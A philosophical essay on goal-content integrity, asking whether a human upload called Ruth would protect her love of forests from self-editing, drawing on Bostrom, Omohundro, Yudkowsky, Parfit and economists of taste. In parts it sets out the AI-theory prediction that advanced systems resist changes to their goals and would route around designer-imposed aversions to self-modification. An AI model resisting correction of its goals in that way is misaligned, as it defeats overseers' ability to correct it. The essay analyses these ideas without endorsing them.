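# Goal-content integrity and whether it protects aesthetic preferences

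## The argument that agents protect their final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) used the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's reason to prevent changes to what it ultimately wants. In the theory of advanced artificial intelligence, the idea supports the prediction that a capable machine will protect whatever goals it starts with. But the reasoning isn't specific to machines. It should apply to any mind that can foresee the effects of editing itself, which could include an upload, a software mind that reproduces the structure and workings of a particular human brain. Suppose that Ruth, who has loved forests since childhood, has become an upload. She can now inspect her own workings, and she could delete that love in an afternoon without changing anything else about herself. Is there reason to expect that she would?

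Bostrom thinks that an upload might inherit its human original's motives and keep some of them through later enhancement, though he warns that the copying, or careless changes afterwards, could corrupt them. We can assume that Ruth's copying went well and that her love came through intact. That love is a taste, meaning a lasting disposition to like or seek some sights, sounds, places or works over others. Bostrom includes "a taste for refined culture" in a list of final values that people associate with wisdom and that a superintelligence might lack. This suggests that the argument can apply to tastes, even though the standard examples in this literature concern paperclips, chess and the digits of pi.

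A final goal, or terminal goal, is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means. Ruth used to take an early train to reach the woods. Taking the train was a subgoal, and she would have dropped it if someone had offered her a lift. It is harder to say whether the woods were a final goal.

Economists represent what an agent wants as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is. If Ruth's function gives 10 to a world where the old forest stands and 4 to the same world with a car park there, she prefers the forest. When she is unsure what an action will lead to, she multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. The function summarizes how Ruth would choose. Human brains don't contain a table of such numbers, and hers wouldn't on the day of her upload.

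### From the book-lover to the book-burner

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. He called this tendency a "drive", meaning only that it will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom disliked the word because it suggests a felt urge, of the kind people sometimes resist through willpower. People fill in their tax returns without any urge to do so, because they can see what happens if they don't. Similarly, the prediction about Ruth requires only that she sees a reason to stop when she is about to press delete, not that she feels a pang.

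Omohundro outlined the argument in a talk at the University of Memphis in March 2008 and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal and whatever the system's design. Such a system can alter its own software. A change that makes it run faster or learn more quickly benefits it for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly shifts its goals lasts just as long and may make it behave very badly, by its present standards, throughout that time.

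His example is an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning them, it would use all its competence to destroy books, which is worse than merely failing to protect them. A book-loving agent that foresaw this would try to prevent the change.

Omohundro's example is close to a case about taste, but it depends on two features that Ruth's case may not share. First, the new goal is the reverse of the old one. Ruth's edit would leave her indifferent to forests, with no wish to burn them, so she stands to lose less. Second, "loves" is ambiguous. If the agent wants books to exist, then burning them is a disaster by its own standards, and Omohundro's conclusion follows easily. If it only likes the pleasure of reading, and the change gives it equal pleasure in bonfires, it is much less clear what it has lost.

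Applied to Ruth, the argument runs as follows:

1. After the edit, Ruth will act on whatever goals she then has.
2. She can foresee this before the edit.
3. She must decide now, and she decides by the goals she has now.
4. By those goals, a future in which she acts on behalf of forests is better than one in which she does not.
5. So she has a reason to keep the love.

A little notation makes it plain how much this proves. Let U be the utility function Ruth has now and V the one she would have after the edit. Later on, she will choose from the plans open to her the one with the highest expected score on whichever function she then has. Call the winning plans p(U) and p(V). Today she is choosing between a future that follows p(U) and a future that follows p(V), and she scores both with U. Since p(U) is by definition the plan that does best on U,

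E[U(p(U))] ≥ E[U(p(V))],

where E stands for the expected value. By her present standards the edit can at best break even. Suppose, to put figures on it, that U simply counts hectares of old woodland still standing, and that Ruth controls enough money to keep 1,000 of them. If she keeps her love she protects all 1,000. If she deletes it she sells half the land and spends the proceeds on something that the new Ruth likes better. The new Ruth may be delighted with the bargain, but her delight earns nothing on U, and the comparison today is 1,000 against 500.

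If Ruth has no land and no influence over anyone who does, the same number of hectares will stand whether or not she cares, so a function that counts only hectares gives her no reason to keep caring. Her reason to protect the goal is purely instrumental, and it is only as strong as the difference her caring would make.

The inequality also assumes that the edit leaves her with the same plans to choose from, that U scores what happens in the world rather than which utility function she has, and that she predicts the results correctly. Both authors allow exceptions, which Omohundro attributes to the utility function being a physical thing that takes up storage and that other agents may be able to inspect. Some critics object instead to step 3, denying that rationality requires an agent to keep judging by its current goals.

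Omohundro argues that an advanced mind would have a utility function because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying every fare and ending no better off. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent immune to this kind of loss behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Omohundro expects a system that can rewrite itself to find and remove such loops, and to write its goals down explicitly so that its later versions serve the same ends. This is the most speculative part of his case when applied to Ruth. Human likings are tangled, and the theorem does not show which of hers would survive being made consistent.

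Bostrom's version, four years later, assumes less. An agent is more likely to act in future to realise its present final goals if it still has them then, and this gives it a present instrumental reason to prevent their alteration. Bostrom offers no theorem and doesn't claim that the agent maximises anything perfectly. The reason can be weak, and other reasons can outweigh it. He adds in a parenthesis that the argument "applies only to final goals", and that an intelligent agent will routinely want to change its subgoals as it learns more. This restriction matters for tastes. The argument never protected Ruth's loyalty to the early train, which was a means of reaching her destination, and it doesn't protect her love of forests if that is more like a means than a final goal.

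Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival for software minds. Humans find this hard to believe because they usually want survival for its own sake. But a mind that can duplicate itself and move between bodies need not care much about any one running copy. If Ruth's hardware fails while a duplicate who loves forests keeps running, the duplicate can still look after the 1,000 hectares, whereas if Ruth keeps running without that love, perhaps nobody will.

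### The murder pill

An older thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), makes the same point more simply. It appears in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, whose draft is dated 31 August 2006 and which Oxford University Press published in 2008 in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Yudkowsky was replying to people who thought a reliably benevolent AI was impossible because any sufficiently powerful AI could rewrite its own code and remove any constraints its makers had imposed. He agreed that it could but denied that it would therefore want to. A superintelligence could presumably bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it does not follow that the future will be full of enormous cheesecakes. Similarly, he wrote that he would not knowingly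 take a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that other people not die.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, imagine someone offering Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people, and expect that he would likely refuse it. They argue that, for the same reason, an AI that can accurately predict the effects of changing itself will in most cases leave its utility function alone. They conclude that if a mind that prefers to be benevolent will keep that preference by itself, its designers need not add a conscience to restrain it, and can concentrate on finding such a mind. Omohundro instead drew a warning from the same logic, since a chess machine will protect its goal of playing chess just as firmly. The 2010 paper also calls static moral values clearly undesirable,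 and remarks that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

The name "murder pill" appears in a forum post from October 2010, *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* by erratio (2010), in which the pill makes murder seem acceptable to Gandhi and leaves his other values unchanged. Versions of the pill therefore have at least three different effects: making him enjoy murder, making him want to kill, and making him stop minding murder. These differences usually don't matter, but they do for tastes, because Yudkowsky's original pill, strictly speaking, instils a taste. Gandhi's stated reason for refusing it is that people would die, not that he objects to the taste itself. If he could be certain of never acting on the new enjoyment, or of acting on it only in a video game, that reason would no longer apply, although he might well find another. The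 murder pill is therefore good evidence that an agent will protect a goal about the world, but poor evidence that it will protect its pattern of enjoyments when they have no effect on the world.

The post also describes a case that challenges the argument. Charlie is so depressed that he is certain life is meaningless, and he refuses a harmless pill that would cure him because he does not want his future self to live under what he now considers a delusion. He reasons as Gandhi does, yet most people would like him to take the pill. One commenter replied that it depends on what else Charlie values. If he cares about his family, and his depression hurts them, he has a reason to take it. That seems right, and it applies to Gandhi and Ruth as well. An agent with several goals judges a change to any one of them by all of them together, so the argument creates a presumption that the agent will protect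 each goal but does not guarantee it.

Another commenter mentioned Greg Egan's short story "Axiomatic", in which a man opposed to killing buys a neural implant that will let him kill the robber who shot his partner. He knowingly takes this version of the murder pill because he also wants revenge. The effect is temporary, but by the end he plans to get a permanent implant. He now judges the next edit by his new outlook, as step 3 implies.

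For Ruth, the corresponding offer is a taste pill, which removes or replaces an aesthetic preference and changes nothing else. The murder pill example surely gets part of its force from the moral objection to murder, which most readers would raise before thinking about goals. That objection doesn't apply to Ruth losing her fondness for beech woods, so if she refuses the taste pill, the explanation has to lie in how she holds the taste.

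### Four ways of holding a taste

Ruth may hold her love of forests as a final goal about the world. With this world-directed taste, she wants forests to exist and flourish whether or not she ever walks in one, and she would pay to save a valley closed to all visitors. The argument then applies in full, because deleting the love would leave forests with one fewer defender, and Ruth, who still loves them when she decides, counts that as a loss.

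Or the forest may matter to her only for the enjoyment it gives, which makes the taste enjoyment-based. She then wants the enjoyment for its own sake, and the taste is a fact about where she finds it. In the notation above, deleting the taste does not replace U with V. U counts enjoyment both before and after the edit, and only the experiences that produce it change. Goal-content integrity therefore doesn't settle whether Ruth should keep the taste, which depends on whether she would enjoy herself more with it or without it. Omohundro's talk includes a parallel example of a chess robot, whose goal could be to win games or to make the number in its internal register of wins as large as possible. If its goal is the second, it can raise the number directly without playing chess.

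A taste can also be a learned means to an end. Perhaps Ruth found as a student that an hour among trees cleared her head before an examination, went back whenever she needed it, and came to feel drawn to woods without recalling why. The attraction is then a subgoal whose purpose she has forgotten, and Bostrom's parenthesis about subgoals applies to it. If uploads do not get tired, or can rest more quickly, she can let it go as she would the train. On Omohundro's view, a feeling that serves none of an agent's goals has no protection, however strong it is. He considers designers who give a system a kind of nausea at the thought of changing its own code, and he predicts that the system will treat the nausea as another obstacle and build a proxy to make the changes.

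Lastly, loving forests may be part of how Ruth sees herself, so that she wants to be a person who loves them. The edit would frustrate this preference about her own preferences even if it affected no trees and she lost no enjoyment. But such a preference also breaks one of the assumptions behind the inequality, because the function now scores Ruth's own mind as well as what happens around her. The general argument therefore cannot settle whether she should refuse the edit, which depends on what her self-image contains. Someone who sees herself as a lover of forests has a reason to refuse the taste pill, while someone who prides herself on always changing may have a reason to accept it.

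Most real tastes probably mix several motives. Ruth may want the valley saved, enjoy her walks, go partly out of habit and be a little vain about it, without being able to say how much each matters. She could find out more by asking herself whether she would give up money for a forest she will never see, whether she would accept an equal pleasure from another source, and whether she would mind learning that her love of the valley would fade by itself next year. Her answers might surprise her, since, as Yudkowsky and colleagues point out, people cannot see how complex their ultimate values are through brief introspection. Bostrom separates a change in one's final goals from a change in one's beliefs about them. If Ruth concludes that she only ever wanted the calm, only her beliefs about her goals have changed, and she can delete the taste without affecting anything the argument covers.

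Ruth would need to be right about that before she made the edit. If she were wrong, the edit would also remove her motive for undoing it. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to study themselves in detail and clarify their goals before they change anything, and Ruth should do the same whether or not she values the forests for their own sake.

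## The view that tastes are protected like any other final goal

Suppose Ruth examines her love of forests and finds that, besides wanting the calm they give her, she wants forests to exist, and she can find no further purpose that this wish serves. On one view, the wish is therefore a final goal, and goal-content integrity covers it like any other. On this view, Ruth has the same kind of reason to keep the wish as Gandhi has to refuse the murder pill.

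The case for this view begins with the scope of Bostrom's argument, which is limited to final goals but places no limit on what those goals are about. The reasoning is the same whether an agent wants fewer murders or more beech trees. One of his examples of a possible final goal is counting the grains of sand on Boracay, so a goal can hardly fall outside the argument for being trivial or eccentric. Anyone who expects an upload to protect her honesty but not her taste in landscape has to do more than call it a taste. They have to show that it makes less difference to what she does, or that she never held it as a final goal.

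### Wanting the forest as well as the walk

A sceptic might say that people who claim to want a forest for its own sake may only like walking in forests, or like the thought of them. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined a device that gives its user any experience she chooses while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Once inside, she believes that everything is really happening. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life, and inferred that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

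In a later discussion, from 1989, he describes a man who is happy because he believes that his family love him and that critics admire his work. They are all deceiving him, and he will never find out. Few people would wish such a life on their children. The man wants his family's love, and he takes pleasure in it because he thinks it is real. His pleasure depends on his caring about that love, so pleasure can't be all he cares about.

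Ruth's walks may well be simulations, which would put her partly in the machine already. A simulated valley can be as lovely as she likes even if the real one is gone. A company could offer to cut down the trees in the real valley, improve her simulated walks and erase her memory of the deal. She should accept if she cares only about enjoyment. If she refuses, the natural explanation is that she wants the real trees to be there.

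Nozick's own examples are mostly about achievement, friendship and love, so the step to tastes depends on cases like this one, about which readers may disagree. People may also refuse the machine because they prefer whatever is familiar. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* reports studies in which people imagine that they already live in the machine, and most choose to stay. That weakens the inference about what most people want, but the view about Ruth requires only that some people want some things in this way. A liking for the familiar would hardly explain why someone gives money to save a forest on a continent she has never visited.

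Ruth might accept all this and still want only that the world contain beautiful places of any kind. She could then accept an edit that made her love coral reefs instead of woods, provided that she would protect the reefs as effectively. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a different attitude, a bias towards keeping what has value even when something of greater value could replace it. A person may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to her, rather than simply adding up the value it contains. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's example of someone who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one. Cohen objects that this person treated the first statue as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". If Ruth values her valley as Cohen describes, even very beautiful reefs would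 not make up for losing it.

Nebel is not convinced that Cohen has justified the bias. Suppose you lose one of Princess Diana's dresses but acquire another that is equally valuable in the same way. Neither dress is valuable merely as a means, yet it isn't obvious that you have any special reason for regret. *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2022) argues that standard theories of value fit our judgements about Cohen's cases just as well, though it offers a further case that supports him. This dispute matters little for the question about Ruth, because Cohen and his critics are asking what people have reason to care about, whereas goal-content integrity concerns whatever the agent does care about. If Ruth wants this valley to stand, she has an instrumental reason to go on wanting it, even if she has no good reason to prefer it to the reefs.

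Her reason for wanting the valley kept matters more. Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that we have reason to preserve things because people form attachments to them and severing those attachments is painful. An upload might be able to remove an attachment painlessly. If Ruth wanted the valley kept only to spare herself that pain, a painless edit would give her everything she wanted, even if the valley were not kept.

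Nebel also discusses Samuel Scheffler's view that our reasons to preserve a valuable thing depend on our actually valuing it. On that view, after the edit Ruth no longer has her reason to protect the valley and does nothing wrong by selling it. But when she is deciding whether to have the edit, she still values the valley, so she still has a reason to protect it. That reason counts against handing the valley to someone who will have no reason to protect it.

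### One want among many

Even a sincere love of forests may be a small part of what Ruth wants. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia article about AI alignment, quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake. The list includes life, knowledge, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. It has separate entries for beauty "in objects contemplated" and "aesthetic experience", so someone could want both the forest and the walk. *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011) cites the same Frankena textbook.

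The obvious way to shorten such a list is to claim that people want some items only as means to others. The Arbital article suggests testing these claims by looking for a better means to the same end. More freedom often makes people happier, so an agent that cared only about happiness might promote freedom while it had little power. With more power, it would skip freedom and create a vast number of brains set to maximum happiness. If that seems to leave out something we wanted, we didn't want freedom only for the happiness it brings. Likewise, an agent that cared only about Ruth's happiness could stimulate it directly and give up the valley. If she would regard that as a loss, she valued the valley as more than a means to happiness.

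Another argument against treating a taste as a final goal is that its origin was accidental. Ruth loves forests because she grew up near one, and in another childhood she might have loved the sea. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky considers boredom, the dislike of doing the same thing over and over, which he thinks is just as accidental. He argues that most possible goal-directed minds would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best thing they had found. He still counts boredom as an extremely important human value, because a mind with all our other values but not that one might replay a single excellent experience until the end of time. The values that people consider universal are physically present in their brains in the same way as the ones they consider provincial. If that is right, the accident of Ruth's childhood explains how she came to have the goal but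 doesn't make it any less final.

### What a weak taste is worth

Suppose that Ruth has 100 units of resources to divide between forests and all her other aims. Let f be the amount she spends on forests and a the amount she spends on everything else, and suppose that her present values give each division the score

U = 3√a + √f.

The 3 means that her other aims matter much more to her. The square roots mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before. The first unit spent on forests adds a full point, while the hundredth unit spent on other aims adds only about 0.15. She therefore does best to move resources to forests until the next unit would add the same amount in either place, which happens when a is nine times f. That means spending 90 on other aims and 10 on forests, which scores 28.46 + 3.16, or about 31.6.

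If Ruth deletes the taste, her later self has no use for forests and spends all 100 on other aims. By Ruth's present values, that scores 30.0, which is 1.6 points lower than if she kept the taste. Her later self will be quite content, because her own scale leaves out forests. On that scale, 30.0 is the highest possible score, and the old plan would have earned only 28.5.

A much weaker taste gives the same result. If forests had a tenth of the weight, so that their term was 0.1√f, Ruth would spend only about a ninth of a unit on them, and deletion would still lower her score, though by less than 0.02 points. Even the faintest taste counts as long as the first small amount spent on it adds more to her score than the last small amount spent elsewhere. This can fail without diminishing returns. If her score were 3a + f, she would spend nothing on forests even while she loved them, and deleting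 the love would make no difference.

Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that losing even one part of what we value could, in some cases, leave the future worthless. Arbital treats this fragility as a separate thesis from complexity and illustrates it with a 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness. An AI working from 950 of those bytes might achieve none of the value, rather than the 95 per cent one might have hoped for. Ruth's loss is milder because her function adds its parts together. Her score falls from 31.6 to 30.0, so she keeps almost exactly 95 per cent of it. If her function multiplied the parts, as in a^0.9 × f^0.1, her best plan would again be 90 and 10, but spending nothing on forests would reduce the whole score to zero. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every loss is this severe, and losing a love of forests probably wouldn't be. Most people would call a life without forests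 poorer, but not worthless. The case for protecting Ruth's taste therefore rests on its being one of her many separate final goals, and fragility adds little to it.

### Why deletion gains nothing

The forest figures are one case of the inequality by which an edit can at best break even. It holds even if the edited Ruth doesn't pursue any goal well. She might love reefs, love nothing, or choose by tossing a coin. The unedited Ruth could carry out any plan q that the edited Ruth would, so q can't score higher than p, the best plan by her present values. If spending all 100 units on other aims were the best plan, she could adopt it without the edit.

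Bostrom uses the same idea in two footnotes. In one, he considers an agent that might gain from adopting altruistic goals, and points out that it could keep its old goals and act at each moment as if it had the new ones. The other is about information, which never has negative value in formal models because someone who has learned a fact can still decide as she would have without it, much as Ruth can still act as if she didn't love forests. Bostrom warns that these models assume that knowledge has no value in itself and that other agents can't see into one's mind.

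The result about tastes depends on similar conditions. The edit must bring no benefit of its own. If it frees memory, spares Ruth grief over forests she can't save, or earns her a payment, the edited Ruth has options that the unedited Ruth can't copy. Nobody else may react to the edit either. A partner who can read Ruth's goals won't treat her as indifferent to forests merely because she acts that way. Finally, she must carry out her best plan.

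People often fail that last condition. If Ruth gets carried away and spends half her resources on forests, she scores only 28.3 and would have done better to delete the taste. But she has to spend 36 units on forests before she merely breaks even with deletion, with 24 points from her other aims and 6 from forests. She can therefore spend more than three times the ideal amount on forests and still be better off keeping her love of them.

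### Wants that no function describes

Critics can fairly object that nobody's wants fit a formula like 3√a + √f. People can't compare some of their options, their wants shift with their moods, and their preferences are occasionally circular. If the proof applies only to a mind with a tidy utility function, we may not learn much from it about an upload copied from a human brain.

Part of the proof still holds without numbers, because the edit gives Ruth no plan that she couldn't have carried out anyway. If she can't say whether saving a forest is better or worse than funding an orchestra, deleting her love of forests won't give her an option that she now prefers. Circular preferences are harder. If she prefers the forest to the orchestra, the orchestra to a library and the library to the forest, no plan is best, so the proof has nothing to use as p. Bostrom accepts that human goals can be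 inconsistent and that some people might want to change them for that reason. Ruth could break the circle by giving up the forest or either of the others, or she might leave it alone. Bostrom remarks that someone with incoherent beliefs about probability loses little by having them if they never meet a clever bookmaker, and the same seems true of circular preferences.

Untidy wants therefore weaken the case for keeping a taste, but they also weaken the case for keeping a moral value. Gandhi's wants were presumably as untidy as anyone's, so if untidiness removed the protection from Ruth's love of forests, it would also remove it from his opposition to killing.

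People can also hold on to a taste without scoring outcomes. In *Aesthetic Commitments and Aesthetic Obligations*, Cross (2022) discusses Marcel, the narrator of Proust's novel, who weeps over the hawthorns he must leave and promises that even in Paris he will go out to see them each spring. Cross analyses a commitment as two intentions, one to pursue something and another to keep the first intention. He suggests that people make such commitments when they fear drifting away from who they are, and Marcel sees value in remaining someone who finds hawthorns beautiful. His second intention plays the same role as goal-content integrity but doesn't require a utility function. Such an intention can also protect a taste that makes no difference to the world, since Ruth might be committed to loving forests even if she could do nothing for them.

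Kubala (2018), in *Grounding Aesthetic Obligations*, goes further and argues that such commitments can bind us as promises do. A person makes the promise to herself, and its authority comes from her sense of what matters most in her life. The obligation is to give something one's attention, which Kubala distinguishes from any duty to preserve works of art. It would therefore protect Ruth's walks more directly than her valley. Other philosophers doubt that aesthetic obligations exist, or think that they are really moral ones. Kubala (2020), in *Aesthetic obligations*, considers the second doubt the more serious challenge. It need not trouble Ruth, since she would have no less reason to keep her promise if it turned out to be a moral one.

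An older objection, which goes back to Hobbes, is that if Ruth can release herself from a promise whenever she likes, it never bound her. Kubala answers by distinguishing breaking a promise to oneself from changing one's mind. Later in the novel, Marcel feels that he ought to get down from a carriage to look at three trees, but he lets it drive on. He hasn't decided that the trees don't matter, and he feels as though he had broken his word to a dead man. For Cross, too, releasing oneself from a commitment takes serious thought about its place in one's life.

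By this standard, Ruth may delete her love of forests if she has thought it over and concluded that it is no longer worth having. If she still thinks it is worth having but deletes it because the valley has become expensive this year, she breaks her promise. Marcel could at least tell from his sadness that he had let himself down. Ruth's edit would probably remove the sadness along with the love, so she would have to recognise before making it that it would break her promise.

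## The view that most tastes are not final goals

In an old joke, a man is glad he doesn't like spinach, because if he liked it he would eat it, and he can't stand it. *Garner's Modern American Usage* credits the joke to the American lawyer Clarence Darrow, but *Irish bull* (O'Toole, 2017) traces it to the novelist George Sand's private journal from around 1835. *I don't eat spinach. If I ate it I might like it* (Popik) reprints a version about lettuce from a 1909 humour magazine.

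The man in the spinach joke reasons as Omohundro's book-loving agent does. He foresees that changing his tastes would change what he does, judges the new behaviour by his present tastes, and concludes that he is better off as he is. This reasoning sounds sensible when it is about books but silly when it is about spinach. Anyone who thinks that goal-content integrity leaves most tastes unprotected can start from that contrast. Because Bostrom limits his argument to final goals, they only have to show that an ordinary taste isn't one.

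In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, David Enoch borrows the joke about the child who hates spinach from Christine Korsgaard and turns it into a test. He compares the child with a woman who is glad she wasn't born in the Middle Ages, because she would have believed that the sun goes round the earth, and a man who is glad he didn't grow up in the eighteenth century, because he would have accepted slavery. Neither of these remarks is funny. Enoch explains that the child's only reason to avoid spinach is his dislike of it. If he liked spinach, he would no longer have that reason, yet he still applies it to the imagined case. The earth's orbit doesn't depend on what anyone believes, and most of us think the same is true of the wrongness of slavery.

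Enoch argues that moral talk aims at objective truth, and he grants that it could fail to reach it. Goal-content integrity requires even less, since a machine that wants paperclips can prefer a future with more of them, whether or not it will still want them then, without any view about objective value. The test helps with the question about Ruth by showing how someone holds a preference. If she would apply the preference even to a future in which she has lost it, she has something to protect.

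He leaves taste in music as an exercise for the reader, and the answer seems to depend on the listener. "I'm glad I don't like accordions, because I'd listen to them all day, and I can't bear them" repeats the spinach joke, but a critic who says the same about music she considers shallow might mean it seriously. If Ruth says she is glad to love forests because otherwise she would sell the valley and the trees would go, nobody will laugh. So the joke suggests that many of our likings for foods, colours and tunes belong in the same class as spinach, but not that every taste does.

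### Wanting something only while one wants it

These likings are what Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes as desires that are "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises tonight may want this only if she still feels like swimming then. If the desire fades before then, she loses nothing by not swimming. Parfit thinks that many desires are like this when we expect satisfaction from fulfilling them or distress from not fulfilling them, because once the desire has gone, we would feel neither.

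Suppose that Ruth wants to walk in a beech wood on Sunday, provided that she still wants to on Sunday. There are three ways this could turn out:

- She still wants to walk, and she does.
- She still wants to walk, and something keeps her at home.
- She no longer wants to walk.

Her desire makes walking better than being stuck at home wanting to walk, but it doesn't determine how good it would be to stop wanting the walk. That depends on what else she would do with the day. If she would go to a concert and enjoy it less than a walk in the wood, she has a reason to keep the desire, and if she would enjoy it more, she has a reason to drop it. Either reason comes from her interest in a good Sunday, and the desire to walk gives her no separate reason to preserve it.

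This is the strongest point for the view. Step 4 of the argument about Ruth's edit was that, by her present goals, a future in which she acts on behalf of forests is better than one in which she doesn't. A conditional taste can't support that step, because it doesn't apply to a future in which she has lost it.

Parfit contrasts such desires with others that aren't conditional. He imagines meeting a stranger on a train and coming to want her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his wish will not last. He wants her to succeed even after he has stopped caring. He also wants Venice never to be destroyed. He imagines working for fifty years to save it and paying regularly into a preservation fund, and says that during those years he would want the city saved even if he later stopped caring about it.

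Philosophers disagree about whether we have reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. Parfit argues that we don't, but Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead* ends with doubts about Parfit's case. Ruth doesn't need to settle this dispute, because she decides while she still has the desire.

A love of Venice is surely in large part a love of how it looks, which makes Venice an awkward example for anyone who claims that no taste is a final goal. But two people could share a taste for Venetian façades, and perhaps only one of them would want the city to outlast his enjoyment of it.

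Parfit also discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to value security and status in twenty years. The young man might think his future values worthless and ignore them. Or he might treat both sets of values as mere preferences under a higher principle, which Nagel words as "Live in the life-style of your choice", and keep his options open for middle age. Parfit thinks it would be irrational to treat one's ideals as mere preferences, because that would mean giving values one believes are worthless the same weight as values one believes are justified.

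Most tastes do not seem to be final goals. A teenager who loves loud guitars and expects to prefer string quartets at sixty has no need to prevent the change. She can follow the principle of listening to whatever she enjoys, which stays the same when her taste changes.

### Loving music as a skill

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) gave this idea a mathematical form in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. They proposed that economists should treat people's basic tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person, and look for a change in prices or incomes when behaviour changes. Music seems an obvious counterexample, since people who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it. The Victorian economist Alfred Marshall had explained this as a change in the listener's tastes.

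Stigler and Becker explain it as a change in skill. In their model, the listener's utility function is U(M, Z), where M is the amount of music appreciation she has and Z stands for everything else she consumes. She can't buy appreciation in a shop. She produces it from the time she spends listening, t, and from a stock of training and experience that they call music capital, S:

M = M(t, S).

More capital makes each hour more productive, and listening builds up capital. The function U never changes.

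Suppose an hour of listening yields 1 unit of appreciation for a beginner and 3 units for the same person after years of concerts. A unit then takes her twenty minutes instead of an hour. Economists call this time a shadow price, because she gives it up even though nobody charges her for it. She consumes more appreciation as its shadow price falls, just as people eat more strawberries in June, when they are cheaper. Her listening hours may rise or fall, depending on how strongly she responds to the lower shadow price. If she goes from six hours a week to three, her appreciation still rises from 6 units to 9.

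The model also subtracts from the present hour whatever time it will save her later by adding to her skill. If a beginner's hour will save her fifteen minutes in years to come, it counts as only forty-five minutes spent. That saving shrinks towards the end of life, when she has little time left to use the skill. An upload who didn't expect to grow old could go on treating each concert as training.

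Suppose Ruth's skill at enjoying forests is 3, her skill at enjoying the sea is 1, and she has ten free hours a week. If she spends them all in the woods, she gets 30 units of enjoyment. If a pill only wipes out her forest skill, the most she can get is 10 units, by spending all ten hours by the sea. She has a good reason to refuse the pill, but only because she would lose something useful, as she would if she burned down her house. If the pill instead swaps the two skills, she can get 30 units by the sea, and she no longer has that reason to refuse. On this model, changing a taste is changing a means, and Bostrom expects intelligent agents to change their means routinely.

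Stigler and Becker treat heroin as the opposite case. Each dose adds to the user's euphoria now but reduces the capital he uses to produce euphoria later, so he may take more and more of the drug while getting less and less from it. They say he would be better off if some technology reduced this effect, and tentatively suggest methadone. So the model also explains how someone could want to be rid of a craving without any change in what he ultimately wants.

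Stigler and Becker say that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and they defend it as useful for explaining behaviour. A music lover's diary of thirty years of concert-going would fit their account and Marshall's equally well. *Demand*, a handbook chapter on the economics of culture, reports an Italian survey in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians were more selective. This could be because practice makes more kinds of music enjoyable, or because people with wide tastes are more likely to take up an instrument.

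The model also has an internal difficulty, because music appreciation remains in the utility function as something the listener wants for its own sake. If Ruth's function contains forest appreciation as a separate item, then 30 units of sea appreciation don't replace what she has lost, and the exchange of skills may leave her worse off. She is equally well off only if the item is broader, such as enjoyment or the appreciation of beautiful places. Stigler and Becker's claim that basic tastes hardly differ between people suggests the broader item, because a person who grew up by the sea would then have the same function as Ruth and a different stock of skills. But they offer that claim as a useful assumption for economists, so Ruth would still have to find out whether it is true of her.

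### Comparing the two pills

The murder pill seems clearly worth refusing, while many taste pills seem harmless. The cases differ in at least four respects, but only one determines whether goal-content integrity applies.

| | Murder pill | Typical taste pill | What the difference affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the value | Very strong | Often weak | How much the agent stands to lose |
| Victims | People die | None | How strongly other people object |
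| Effect on the value | Reverses it, in the usual version | Removes or replaces it | How much the agent stands to lose, if anything |
| Object of the value | Other people's lives | The agent's own enjoyment | Whether the agent stands to lose anything |

The strength of a preference can't, in principle, determine whether Ruth has a reason to keep it. As the earlier arithmetic showed, even a faint wish for forests to exist can give her a faint reason to keep that wish, while a very strong liking might give her no such reason. For example, someone could adore coffee and still not mind if a pill made her adore tea just as much instead.

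The rest of us would stop Gandhi from taking the pill because of the people he would then kill. In the argument, though, those people matter only because Gandhi cares about them, and an agent whose goal is to count grains of sand has the same kind of reason to protect that goal.

Reversing a value makes things worse only if losing it would already be a loss. Ruth would do forests more harm if she hated them than if she merely stopped caring, which makes reversal look more promising. But the man in the joke is also contemplating a reversal, from loathing spinach to liking it, and it would do him no harm.

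The remaining difference is what each person values. Gandhi wants other people to live, which doesn't depend on how he feels about it. The coffee drinker wants to enjoy her mornings, and the pill would let her. A person who wants a valley to survive still has something to lose from a pill that removes this value, even if the value is weak and no one would be harmed by its loss. But a pill that reverses a strong value need not take anything from a person who wants only to enjoy herself.

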